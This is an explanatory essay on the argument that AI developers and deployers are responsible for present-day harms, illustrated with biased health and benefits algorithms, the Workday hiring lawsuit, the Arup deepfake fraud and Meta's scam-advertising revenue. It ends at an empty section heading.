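# Present-Day AI Harms and the Argument That Developers and Deployers Are Responsible

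## The argument and the terms it uses

Many critics of the artificial intelligence (AI) industry argue that when an AI system harms someone, the people and firms that developed or deployed it should be held responsible. They point to harms that are already happening, such as wrongful arrests after a mistaken face match, and argue that developers and deployers are responsible because these harms result from human decisions about how to design a system, when to release it and where to use it. They usually also argue about what the law should do.

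### The pause letter and the reply

The argument found a wide audience in March 2023. On 22 March the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They warned of machines that might one day outnumber and replace people, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not agree to pause. They also wanted new regulators, outside audits and "liability for AI-caused harm". By early May the letter had more than 27,000 signatures.

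The first work cited in the letter's notes was "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper that criticised the environmental costs and biases of large language models, which produce text from patterns in huge collections of writing. Its authors, Timnit Gebru, Emily M. Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, did not welcome the citation. On 31 March they responded with *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, issued by the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Gebru founded. They objected that talk of powerful digital minds credits software with an agency it does not have. They argued that builders, rather than the systems they build, are accountable, and that the harms are already occurring and "follow from the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems".

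PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* quotes the reply at more length. The four authors named as harms the exploitation of workers and the taking of data without consent, the spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They also rejected the idea that the technological future is already fixed and society must adapt to it. They described the race to build larger models as "a set of decisions driven by the profit motive". That phrase already contains much of the later argument, because calling the race a set of decisions implies that someone made them.

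The authors asked regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and preventing exploitative labour practices. According to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, they shared some of the letter's requests, including systems for marking synthetic media and tracing where it came from. The letter's signatories had also asked for liability, so the two groups agreed that companies should sometimes be liable, but they disagreed about who or what has agency and which harms should come first. Mitchell told Reuters, in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, that ignoring active harms was a privilege some people lack.

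Bender, a linguist, then developed the argument with the sociologist Alex Hanna, DAIR's director of research. Their Scientific American article, *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, lists wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and wage theft through software that manages workers. Bender and Hanna argue that policymakers should distrust research from corporate laboratories and draw on scholarship that investigates such harms, including those that result when institutions hand authority to automated systems. They also wrote that language models cannot reason. That description no longer fits the models of 2026, but the argument about responsibility never depended on it, because a firm makes choices about the system it sells whether the system is capable or poor.

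In their 2025 book *The AI Con*, Bender and Hanna call "AI" a marketing term and recommend speaking of automation instead, then asking exactly what someone is automating. It could be a decision (on bail, a loan, or a job application), the classification of images, the choice of what to show a reader, translation, or the production of text and pictures. With this wording, "the AI turned her down" becomes "the bank automated its loan decisions," which names the actor that the first sentence leaves out.

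One of the book's cases is Robert Williams, whom Detroit police arrested in front of his two young daughters in January 2020 after software matched his driving-licence photograph to an image of a thief. The detectives admitted the mistake only when Williams held the printed image beside his own face. In *On the Very Real Dangers of the Artificial Intelligence Hype Machine*, an extract from the book, Bender and Hanna find a common pattern in such stories, in which someone oversells a system, people use it as advertised, and they or others get hurt. They concede that some stories do not fit, and that in most of those the harm is diffuse or nobody has documented it. This concession matters more than they suggest, because a policy that starts from documented harms will tend to miss those cases.

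### Parties, responsibility and liability

A *developer* is the organisation that builds or trains an AI system or model. A *deployer* is the organisation that uses a system on customers, applicants or citizens, or in its own business. The *user* is the person who instructs the system in a particular case, and the *affected person* is whoever experiences the consequences, often without having chosen the system or known about it. One company can have more than one of these roles. OpenAI, for example, is a developer because it trains models and a deployer because it runs ChatGPT, the chatbot built on them.

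Brookings' *Products liability law as a way to address AI harms* includes a biased mortgage algorithm among the errors to expect. Suppose a software company sells a bank a tool that scores loan applications. The company trained the tool on old lending records that include hardly anyone from one neighbourhood, so the tool scores a sound applicant from that neighbourhood too low. The loan officer follows the bank's procedure and rejects her application.

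*Causal responsibility* means having contributed to a harm. The company, the bank and the officer all have it, and so does the tool, as a worn brake does in a crash. *Moral responsibility* means deserving blame, which depends on what each party knew and could have done. If the bank skipped a simple check against its own past customers that would have exposed the fault, it deserves blame, while an officer who could see only the score may deserve very little. *Legal responsibility* means being liable under the law to pay for the harm or be punished for it. Legislators and courts decide who bears it, and they can assign it to a party that did nothing wrong or fail to assign it to one that did. The second outcome is a real possibility, since Cheong, Caliskan and Kohno (2024), in *Safeguarding human values*, found that it is difficult to hold AI companies responsible for discriminatory outputs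 under US constitutional and civil rights law.

Three legal terms come up constantly:

- *Negligence* is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. The refused applicant would have to show that the bank or the software company did less than a careful firm would have done.
- *Strict liability* is liability for harm caused, whether or not the defendant took reasonable care. Its attraction for critics of the industry is that it would move risk from society to the companies that expect the revenue, as Factkeepers' *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (2026) puts it.
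- *Product liability* is the liability of makers and sellers for harm caused by a defective product, for instance a driverless car that fails to avoid a preventable accident.

The choice among them affects what a court examines. Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, criticizes most approaches to AI safety for examining the technical features of systems and neglecting the workers who design, test and maintain them. Choi proposes shifting attention to those workers, which is the 2023 reply's point in legal terms.

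An *AI agent* is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as running code or using websites. An agent told to book a cheap flight might search several sites, compare fares and pay. *Autonomy* is a system's capacity to choose its own steps without human approval of each one. Autonomy in this sense does not imply that a system can bear blame. For example, nobody blames a chess program for a bad move, even though it chooses every move without human approval.

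### Five premises and two conclusions

Written out in steps, the argument has five premises:

1. The harms are real and happening now.
2. They come from human choices about design, release and use.
3. Those who chose could have known of the risk and reduced it.
4. The system cannot itself answer for harm.
5. Policy should rest on documented harms and bind those who can change their conduct.

The argument's first conclusion, the *responsibility claim*, is that developers and deployers, not the AI system, are answerable for the harm it causes. The second, the *policy claim*, is that law should bind developers and deployers, starting from documented present harms.

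The cases above give some support to premise 1. The fullest statement of premise 2 comes from a law review article, Tschider's *Humans Outside the Loop*, which observes that people take part in every step of making an AI product, from selecting the data to managing the product once it is in use.

Premise 3 is harder to support in general terms. In 2023 more than 250 members of FAccT, a research community on fairness and accountability in computing, signed a statement that the community had long anticipated harmful effects from AI systems and had shown how to design and audit for them. The statement is decent evidence that a careful firm could have known of certain kinds of risk, but not that a particular bank could have found a particular fault.

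Writers often support premise 4 with advice about wording. In *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization*, Bender and Inie (2026) recommend sentences that assign agency to the people using systems and never to the systems. The Turkish news site Bianet gave a similar warning in September in *Bu yazın yapay zekâ abartısına aldanmayın* (2026) ("Don't fall for this summer's AI hype"), saying that describing software as a model out of control attributes the company's agency to its product and helps the company avoid accounting for its acts. The warning may well be right about the effects of such talk, but a rule about wording cannot prove that machines are unfit to bear blame, because it assumes that they are.

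The responsibility claim draws on premises 1 to 4. Without a harm, there is nothing to answer for. Human choice establishes only causal responsibility, which extends to many parties, including the power company in the case of the refused loan. Blame also requires that somebody could have foreseen the risk and done something about it, which premise 3 supplies. Premise 4 then rules out blaming the tool.

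The argument is weak where it relies on the word "human", because users are human too. When a fraudster has a chatbot write a convincing fake letter from someone's bank, the fraudster makes the worst choice. To show that the developer is also responsible, a critic has to identify a further choice, such as releasing the model without a safeguard the company knew how to build. Whether the developer made such a choice varies from case to case.

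The policy claim depends on less of this than its supporters tend to assume. A legislature can impose strict liability on a firm it does not blame, so the claim could hold even if premise 3 fails. It hardly depends on premise 4 either. Even if a system could deserve blame, the law might still make the firm pay, much as employers pay for wrongs that their employees commit at work. The claim does require some link between the firm's conduct and the harm, that such harms are occurring, and premise 5. Premise 5 is a view about how to make policy, so evidence about blame cannot establish it.

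For this reason, the second conclusion does not follow from the first. Someone may agree that the bank wronged the applicant and still think that existing law covers the case. They may also expect a new rule to harm other borrowers more than it helps them. Brookings points out that AI systems can decide more consistently than people do, and a rule that drives out bad scoring tools may also drive out good ones. Agreement about blame also does not settle which harm a rule should address. *Mapping AI Policy* (2026), a working paper from the legal research group LawAI, argues that policymakers must decide this first. The decision can be difficult because the same practice can fit more than one category. In the paper's example, software that charges different customers different prices for the same product can be a privacy harm or an economic one.

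Or a person may want lawmakers to start elsewhere, as the signatories of the pause letter did. Their request for liability presupposes that somebody is answerable when AI causes harm, but they most wanted governments to stop systems that nobody had trained yet.

### Who holds the view today

Critics of AI hype remain the argument's most visible defenders. In November 2026, on the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Bender again urged regulators to attend to the harms AI is already doing to the environment, labour, education and health care (KIRO 7, *UW researcher warns AI hype masks real damage*, 2026). In *Six Problems With Talking About the “Ethical” or “Responsible” Use of “AI”*, Bender and Muldowney (2026) say that their critique is of the systems, the companies behind them and the governments in thrall to those companies, rather than the personal ethics of users.

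Bender and Green propose remedies that go well beyond lawsuits. Interviewed by Hendrix (2025) in *Taking on the AI Con*, Bender described laws that protect workers' right to organise as an important kind of AI regulation. In *Deconstructing AI Hype*, Green (2026) objects to hype because it concentrates power and resources in the AI industry, whether or not its claims are accurate, and proposes collective resistance. A reader could accept both views and have little interest in who pays damages for a wrongly refused loan.

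The camps overlap more than their 2023 dispute suggests. At least five people, including the computer scientists Vincent Conitzer and Roman Yampolskiy, signed both the pause letter and the FAccT statement calling for policy based on existing research into harm.

Consumer advocates tend to make a more legal version of the argument, that using an automated system does not exempt a company from its existing duties. Four US federal agencies took that position in April 2023, when they declared that their existing powers apply to automated systems as they do to any other practice. EPIC, a privacy group, thought it important that the agencies had defined such systems broadly, as software that helps complete tasks or make decisions, so that a company could not avoid its duties by disputing whether its product counts as AI (*Key U.S. Enforcement Agencies Commit to Enforcement of Existing Laws*, 2023).

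The newest adherents are officials in the Trump administration, who accept that companies should pay for what their systems do. They prefer lawsuits to new rules, as Stanciuc reported in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (2026). The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who signed the pause letter, also accepts that companies should pay. But in *Liability, regulation, and AI’s new false dichotomy* (2026), he objects to using liability as an argument against regulation, because without suitable rules courts may have little to enforce.

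## Automated decisions that discriminate

Premises 2 and 3 look strongest in cases of discrimination, because investigators can sometimes examine a decision system, change one of the choices made in building it and measure how much the bias falls. They can seldom do this with other harms.

### The choices behind a score

Most of these systems use past records to predict something about a person, and give the prediction as a score. The organisation using the system treats people above a certain score differently from those below it, and five choices shape the result.

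The developer first picks the *target* (also called the label), which is what the tool will predict. An employer wants good workers, but no database records who is a good worker, so the tool has to predict something that is recorded, such as supervisors' ratings. If supervisors marked women down, a tool that predicts those ratings accurately will mark them down too. The developer also picks which people and facts the tool will learn from. Then someone sets the threshold, which determines how many people with scores near it are rejected.

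The fourth choice is what to check and when. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals used it before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false. The doctors using it could not easily have noticed this, because they see alerts one patient at a time.

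Choosing to let staff overrule an automated decision does little to help people whose cases look normal individually, because bias against a group is often visible only in the totals.

### Health costs as a stand-in for illness

The best-documented example is a commercial product that US health systems used to find patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this type were applied to about 200 million Americans a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, a 2019 paper by Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, examined the product. Outsiders rarely see how such a product works, but these researchers had its inputs, its scores and the later health records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one academic hospital.

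The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, but not race, to predict how much each patient's care would cost the next year. The hospital automatically put forward everyone whose score was above the 97th percentile and asked doctors to consider everyone above the 55th.

Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year on average than White patients. This made cost a flawed target for prediction, even though sick people generally cost more and insurers record every dollar. The researchers point to several likely reasons Black patients received less care, including difficulty getting to appointments, distrust of the health system and the way doctors treat them. Less care led to lower bills and therefore lower scores. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients 3.8, so a Black patient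 had to be sicker to get the same score.

An ordinary accuracy check would have missed this. The researchers' test for bias was whether patients with the same score have the same average outcome whatever their race:

E[Y | R, W] = E[Y | R, B]

Here R is the risk score, Y is the outcome, E is the average, and W and B stand for White and Black patients. When Y is cost, the two sides nearly match. At the median score, later costs averaged $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. When Y is illness, the two sides do not match. A developer who tested the product only against cost, the outcome it was built to predict, would have concluded that it was fair.

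Black patients made up 17.7% of those the algorithm flagged automatically. To estimate the share without the bias, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, until patients at the cutoff were equally ill. The share rose to 46.5%. Both figures are shares of the flagged group, though people often misread them as the proportion of Black patients who got help. The 46.5% is an ideal that no working product reached. When the researchers trained new algorithms on the hospital's data, Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group if the algorithm predicted cost and 26.7% if it predicted active chronic conditions.

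The manufacturer then repeated the analysis on its own national data, covering about 3.7 million patients, and confirmed the result. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. Working with the researchers, it tried a target that combined health with cost, keeping the same sample, predictors and training process. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. Since changing only the target removed most of the bias, this is about as close to an experiment on premise 2 as anyone is likely to get.

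Premise 3 has good but more mixed support. Researchers had known for at least two decades that the health system spends less on Black patients than on others with the same needs, so the risk was discoverable, and the trial with the manufacturer showed that it was reducible. But nearly everyone in the field was doing the same thing. When the Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used algorithms, it also judged them by how well they predicted cost. Obermeyer and colleagues describe the bias as arising from reasonable choices. A firm that makes the same mistake as the rest of its industry deserves some blame for not looking, though probably less than a firm that has seen evidence of the mistake and continues.

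That excuse no longer held after 2019. In October 2019, New York's health and financial regulators wrote to UnitedHealth Group, whose subsidiary Optum made the product, asking it to stop using the algorithm unless it could show that the algorithm did not discriminate. The check has also become easier. In 2025, *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* applied a tool called AEquity to the same case and found that records from 1,024 patients, 3% of those available, were enough to identify the least biased of three possible targets. A developer today would struggle to argue that testing its choice of target is impractical.

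### Nationality in the Dutch benefits system

Leaving race out did not make the American algorithm fair. In the Netherlands, officials put a protected characteristic in.

The Dutch tax authority pays a benefit that covers much of the cost of childcare. From 2013 it used a risk model to select applications for closer checks. The authority both developed and deployed the model, and it chose the risk indicators, including whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. In July 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority concluded that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. Parents' entitlement depended on lawful residence, which a yes-or-no entry for Dutch citizenship did not measure.

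Officials reviewed the applications that scored highest, so in principle a human could overrule the model. But Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the reviewers received no information about why an application had scored high. A reviewer who knows only that an application scored high will tend to look for something wrong with it.

The authority treated small errors, such as a missing signature, as grounds to reclaim the whole benefit, and many parents ended up owing tens of thousands of euros, a debt that could ruin a family. Early estimates put the number of affected parents at about 26,000, but the government has since recognised around 40,000 as victims. That total covers the whole scandal, of which the model was only one part. Fraud teams also pursued the customers of particular childcare agencies, and the all-or-nothing repayments came from a harsh reading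 of the law that the country's highest administrative court upheld until 2019. There would still have been a scandal without the model, but it would probably have fallen less heavily on people without Dutch citizenship.

The consequences were mostly political. In December 2020 a parliamentary inquiry found that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and it criticised ministers, parliament and the courts as well as the tax authority. In January 2021 Prime Minister Mark Rutte's government resigned, though he also led the next one, and prosecutors declined to open a criminal investigation into the tax authority. The data protection regulator later fined the authority €2.75 million for its handling of nationality data, a fine paid by one part of the state to another. Parents became entitled to at least €30,000 each in compensation, funded by taxpayers.

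Both premises clearly hold here. Somebody chose the indicator, and a public body could have known without new research that sorting people by nationality might discriminate. But it is difficult to name an official who faced personal consequences for that choice. The responsibility claim can be true of an organisation without settling whether anyone inside it will be held accountable.

### A software vendor as the employer's agent

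In the Dutch case, one body built and used the system. More often, a developer sells a system to a deployer, and each can blame the other. *Mobley v. Workday*, a lawsuit in the federal court in San Francisco, is the leading American test case for that situation.

Workday sells software that employers use to collect and screen job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through its platform and got none of them. One rejection arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied. In February 2023, Mobley sued Workday but not the employers.

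Workday replied that US employment discrimination law binds employers and employment agencies, and that it is a software vendor. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), Judge Rita Lin agreed that Workday was not an employment agency, because it does not find workers for its customers. But the statutes define an employer to include "any agent" of an employer, and other courts had held that a third party becomes an agent when an employer hands it a traditional function such as hiring. According to the complaint, Workday's customers had given it the job of rejecting some candidates and advancing others. If so, Workday could be liable as an employer.

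The order focuses on the function the employer delegates, regardless of whether a person or a program performs it. This focus also limits who counts as an agent. If an employer sorts applicants by birthdate in a spreadsheet and discards everyone over 40, neither the spreadsheet's maker nor the email provider that delivers the rejections is an agent, because their products took no part in deciding whom to hire.

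Lin also put a hypothetical case to Workday's lawyers, in which a vendor knowingly sells a tool that screens out graduates of historically Black colleges and the employers who buy it do not know this. The employers did not intend to discriminate, so if the law does not cover vendors, apparently nobody is liable for intentional discrimination, even though the vendor plainly intended it.

Under this theory, whether a company calls itself a developer or a deployer does not settle its duties. A developer whose product makes hiring decisions takes on legal duties that normally belong to the deployer, and the deployer keeps its own. In June 2026 Lin went further on the claims under California law. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that Workday had argued that its liability must depend on its customers' liability.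 Lin rejected this and held that an agent is directly liable for its own part in the conduct. How the developer and deployer would share the damages is a separate question.

The theory gives vendors a reason to insist that their tools only provide recommendations, as Workday does. Recruiters' freedom to overrule an output therefore matters legally as well as practically. A vendor looks less like an agent when recruiters weigh each recommendation and often reject it, because they have delegated less. But the vendor is in effect doing the hiring if recruiters accept its recommendations with little scrutiny.

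The surviving claims rest on *disparate impact*, the rule that a practice that looks neutral can be unlawful if it harms a protected group much more than others, so the applicants don't have to show that Workday intended harm. Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination because knowing that a policy hurts a group is not legally the same as intending it to. If the applicants win, the ruling will establish that Workday is legally responsible but show little about whether it is to blame.

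Disparate impact is also under political attack. President Trump ordered federal agencies in April 2025 to stop using the theory in civil rights enforcement, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*, but private lawsuits like Mobley's continued. In May 2025 Lin provisionally let applicants over 40 join together in a nationwide age claim, and more than 15,000 have done so. Workday then argued that federal age law lets employees, but not job applicants, bring disparate-impact claims. HR Dive reports that two federal appeals courts elsewhere have taken that view, but Lin did not. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* records the latest significant ruling, in July 2026, when Lin refused to let Workday take the question straight to the appeals court. Because courts disagree, the age claims could still fail on appeal.

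No court has yet found that Workday's software discriminated against anyone. The rulings so far mostly concern whether the applicants may try to prove that it did, and Workday says they may not. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes two filings from November in which the company asked Lin to stop applicants suing as a group. Workday says there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of the 15,000, and that applicants reported the same rejections or silence from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. If that comparison holds up, it suggests that the features made little difference, which would weaken the plaintiffs' case. But this is only Workday's account of the evidence, and the comparison is crude because different employers attract different applicants. Lin will hear the arguments on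 9 March 2027.

The applicants also lack what might be the most useful evidence. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that in May 2026 a magistrate judge denied them the data from Workday's own bias tests. Workday's lawyers had curated the data, which brought it under attorney-client privilege. A firm's internal tests are the obvious place to look for evidence on premise 3. Some legislatures have responded by requiring bias audits, but a firm can still test its product thoroughly and, in an ordinary lawsuit, withhold the results from the people it may have harmed.

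### Whether the bias belongs to society

One objection to premise 2 is that firms did not create the inequality their systems reproduce. This is largely true. The manufacturer of the health algorithm did not cause Black patients to receive less care, and the algorithm predicted costs accurately. On this view, the manufacturer is not to blame for a disparity that its algorithm only reflected.

The comparison fails because the manufacturer chose which quantity its product would use as a proxy, while a thermometer's maker does not choose which quantity stands for fever. When the manufacturer tried another target, the bias fell by 84%, though American society had not changed. Unequal care was the source of the bias, but the product copied so much of it because of the target chosen. Of these two causes, the manufacturer controlled only the choice of target.

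The reply is weaker where no better target exists. Obermeyer and colleagues mention policing tools that predict recorded crime, which partly reflects where officers spend their time, and hiring tools that predict employers' past decisions or supervisors' ratings. Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reports a similar allegation by the plaintiffs in Mobley's case, that Workday trains its tools on information about employers' existing workforces. Workday disputes the allegation. If every record of good performance reflects past prejudice, changing the target may only replace one bias with another. The firm still chooses whether to sell the tool, and the customer whether to use it, but neither can easily fix it. Premise 3 then supports less blame than it did in the health case, unless the firm knew how bad the records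 were and sold the tool as objective.

### Whether people would decide any better

The other objection is that these systems, though biased, should be compared with the people they replace. Loan officers, judges and recruiters have prejudices too, and they can't be retrained as quickly as software. If a flawed tool is fairer than the people it replaces, it may seem perverse to hold its maker responsible for the remaining bias.

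In the health study, doctors made many of the final decisions about who joined the programme, so the researchers could directly compare the patients who enrolled with the groups that other rules would have picked.

| How patients enter the programme | Black share of those enrolled | Share of all active chronic conditions covered |
|---|---|---|
| Actual enrolment, with doctors deciding | 19.2% | 3.3% |
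| At random among patients with similar scores | 18.3% | 3.4% |
| Highest predicted cost | 17.2% | 4.7% |
| Highest predicted number of chronic conditions | 29.2% | 7.6% |

The doctors' choices enrolled slightly more Black patients than a random draw at the same scores would have, but the difference was not statistically significant. Selecting patients by the biased cost target would have reached more illness overall than the doctors did, but would have enrolled fewer Black patients. The health target did much better on both counts. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the doctors, because they were working from the biased scores and some of their patients were ineligible for administrative reasons. Still, it suggests that having a human make the final decision does little to correct for a badly chosen target.

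Evidence from the courts also supports this objection. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) compared New York judges' bail decisions with an algorithm's predictions of which defendants would fail to return to court. In the paper's simulations, following the algorithm could have cut the number of people jailed before trial by up to 42% without raising the rate of missed court dates, while also reducing racial disparities. The simulations assume that judges would follow the algorithm's advice, which real judges often do not, but the estimated improvement is large enough to take the objection seriously.

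It mainly bears on the policy claim, as a reason not to drive out good tools along with bad ones, and is a much weaker objection to the responsibility claim. A hospital that replaces biased doctors with a less biased algorithm has improved matters and may deserve credit. The algorithm's supplier can still be at fault for choosing a target that leaves out sicker Black patients when a better one was available. The supplier's product should be compared with the one it could reasonably have built, and in the health case the table's last row gives a fair idea of what that was.

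Scale also strengthens the case for holding developers to account. A prejudiced recruiter affects the applicants at one firm, while a fault in widely used screening software can disadvantage the same person at several employers. That scale makes the fault easier to find and fix than a recruiter's prejudice. The manufacturer of the health algorithm, for example, could rerun it with a new target.

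## Fraud carried out with AI tools

Fraud is a harder case for the argument than discrimination because it involves a criminal who means to hurt someone, whereas the developers and deployers in the discrimination cases mostly did not. A criminal who clones a voice to rob a pensioner picks the victim, tells the lie and keeps the money. Premise 2 still holds, but the criminal makes the worst choice. The developer can reply that its software only followed a user's instructions, and that other people use it to narrate audiobooks.

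### A criminal in the chain

Lawyers call the criminal's conduct an *intervening act* because it comes between the defendant's conduct and the harm. In negligence cases, courts often hold that a deliberate crime breaks the chain of causation, so only the criminal is liable. The main exception covers crimes that a careful defendant would have guarded against. A hotel that ignores a broken lock can be liable when a thief walks into the room, because the lock was meant to keep thieves out.

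How far this exception applies to a supplier depends largely on what the supplier knew. A shop that sells a crowbar to a man who has just described the burglary he plans is more responsible than one that sells it to a stranger. Foreseeability alone is a weaker basis for liability, and courts usually want a more specific warning. Every maker of voice-cloning software can foresee that some customers will use it for fraud, but so can every telephone company about its own service. The cost of prevention also matters, since a firm that skips a cheap and effective safeguard will struggle to show that it took reasonable care.

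Profit alone proves little, because any supplier may unknowingly earn money from criminals. But a firm that earns more when fraud continues has a motive not to look for it.

### The theft from Arup

The best-known deepfake fraud took place in January 2024 at the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm. (A deepfake is synthetic video, audio or imagery that imitates a real person.) The South China Morning Post reported that it began in the middle of the month, when a finance employee received a message, seemingly from the company's chief financial officer in Britain, about a secret transaction. An email filter might have caught the message, and the employee could have called the officer on a number he already had. Fortune (2024) reported that he was suspicious at first.

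He put his doubts aside after joining a video call with what looked like the chief financial officer and several other colleagues. AI mattered most at this step, and a developer might have helped here, for instance by blocking imitations of people who had not consented. But nobody has publicly identified the software, so nobody can say what its developer knew or which safeguards it lacked. If the developer had released the model for anyone to run themselves, it could not have cut off the criminals' access.

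Over about a week, the employee made 15 transfers totaling HK$200 million (US$25.6 million) to five Hong Kong bank accounts. A second approval from someone who had not been on the call might have stopped the transfers. The sending bank and the receiving banks could also have held the payments and asked questions. It's hard to know how unusual the transfers looked, since a firm of Arup's size routinely moves large sums.

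The employee discovered the fraud when he raised the matter with headquarters, according to Dezeen. All the money was gone by the time police received a report on 29 January (Hong Kong Free Press' *Multinational loses HK$200 million to deepfake video conference scam* (2024)). Arup said the criminals had not compromised any of its internal systems, which suggests that its payment procedures mattered more than its computer security.

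The inquiry that exposed the fraud would have worked just as well before the first transfer. But in early 2024 a call with several familiar faces still seemed like good evidence, so the employee deserves little blame for trusting it. A company that relies on a video call to authorise large payments today has less of an excuse, partly because Arup's loss became so well known.

### How much fraud involves AI

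The latest official US figures are in the FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026). The bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI in 2025, with reported losses of $893 million. SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) puts reported losses from all cybercrime at $20.877 billion, so the complaints that mentioned AI accounted for about 4% of those losses.

Investment scams accounted for $632 million of the $893 million. Scammers use chatbots to hold thousands of conversations at once and make fake videos of celebrities and executives to promote the schemes. Fraud against businesses using faked messages from executives or suppliers, the category closest to Arup's case, cost $30 million. "Distress" scams, in which the caller may clone the voice of a relative in trouble, cost just over $5 million. People aged 60 or over made 14% of the AI-related complaints but suffered 39%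 of the losses.

These numbers depend on what victims noticed and reported, and many never learn that a chatbot wrote the messages they received. The FBI suspects this is common, because losses from investment scams of every kind exceeded $8 billion. But criminals ran investment scams long before chatbots existed, and some of the victims who mentioned AI would have lost their money without it. The $893 million, which SecureWorld calls a floor, may well be the minimum lost in frauds that involved AI, but the losses AI caused could be lower. The centre had no category for AI-related complaints in earlier years, so we can't compare these losses over time.

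Even less fraud is attributed to AI in British figures. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) cites a trade body's estimate that fraud of all kinds cost £1.3 billion in 2025. The evaluators expected AI to have increased fraud but could not estimate by how much. People are clearly losing money to frauds that use AI, so Premise 1 is secure. But it is not known how much they would have lost anyway, and a law that applied only to losses caused by AI would be hard to administer.

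### Meta's income from scam advertising

Many fraudsters also buy advertisements to reach victims. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reprints a November 2025 Reuters report on internal documents from Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Late in 2024, Meta projected that about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods, including illegal casinos and banned medical products. A narrower internal estimate, limited to scam advertisements with clear signs of fraud, found that Meta's users saw about 15 billion of them a day and that they brought in about $7 billion a year.

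Meta's software estimated how likely each advertiser was to be committing fraud, and the company banned advertisers only when the software was at least 95% certain. Suspects below that level, even those rated 90% likely to be fraudsters, could keep buying advertisements but had to pay more to win the auctions. Somebody at Meta chose that threshold, much as the hospital in the health study chose its cutoff.

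The documents also record that in the first half of 2025, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue, or about $135 million. According to a document from November 2024, the scam advertisements with the highest legal risk earned Meta $3.5 billion every six months, almost certainly more than any settlement with regulators would cost.

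Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the documents gave a selective and distorted view. He called the 10% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it included many legitimate advertisements, but declined to supply a better one. He also said that the 0.15% figure was not a hard limit, and that the higher prices had reduced scam reports and slightly reduced advertising revenue. Meta said that user reports of scam advertisements had fallen by 58% in 18 months and that it had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam advertising so far in 2025. These figures are compatible with the leaked ones, since a company can remove many scams and still earn billions from the rest.

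The strongest evidence on premise 3 comes from Meta's business in China. In 2024 the company found that about 19% of its advertising revenue from China came from scams, illegal gambling, pornography and other banned content. A special enforcement team cut the share to 9% in the second half of the year. Then, according to a document that mentions "follow-up from Zuck", the team had to pause its work, and Meta later disbanded it. By mid-2025 the share had risen again to about 16%. Stone said that the team was always temporary and that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had told staff to redouble their efforts everywhere. Whatever the reason for the change, Meta had shown that it could halve the share within months.

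Most of this evidence is about fraud in general, and many of the scams may have needed no AI, but some used it. Which?'s *Leaked Meta documents predicted 10% of its revenue came from scam ads* (2025) describes an investment scam that ran more than 250 advertisements in a month with deepfakes of the British prime minister, Keir Starmer. Whether or not a scam used AI, Meta is a deployer because it uses automated systems to score advertisers and choose who sees each advertisement. Its personalisation system tended to show more scams to people who had clicked on one. When a Reuters reporter placed fake investment advertisements as a test, Meta's tools offered to improve them with AI.

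Courts have not yet decided whether any of this makes Meta liable. In June 2026 a federal judge in California dismissed a proposed class action by investors who said Meta's AI tools had enabled scams on Facebook. Law360's *Meta Beats Investors' Suit Over AI-Powered Facebook Scams* reports that the judge held that federal securities law barred their state-law claims. That ruling did not clear Meta of wrongdoing. Rhode Island sued Meta in state court in October. *Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the state accuses Meta of helping to create the ads as well as profiting from them. If the state can prove that, Meta will find it harder to claim it was only a bystander to its customers' crimes.

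### Pursuing the toolmaker

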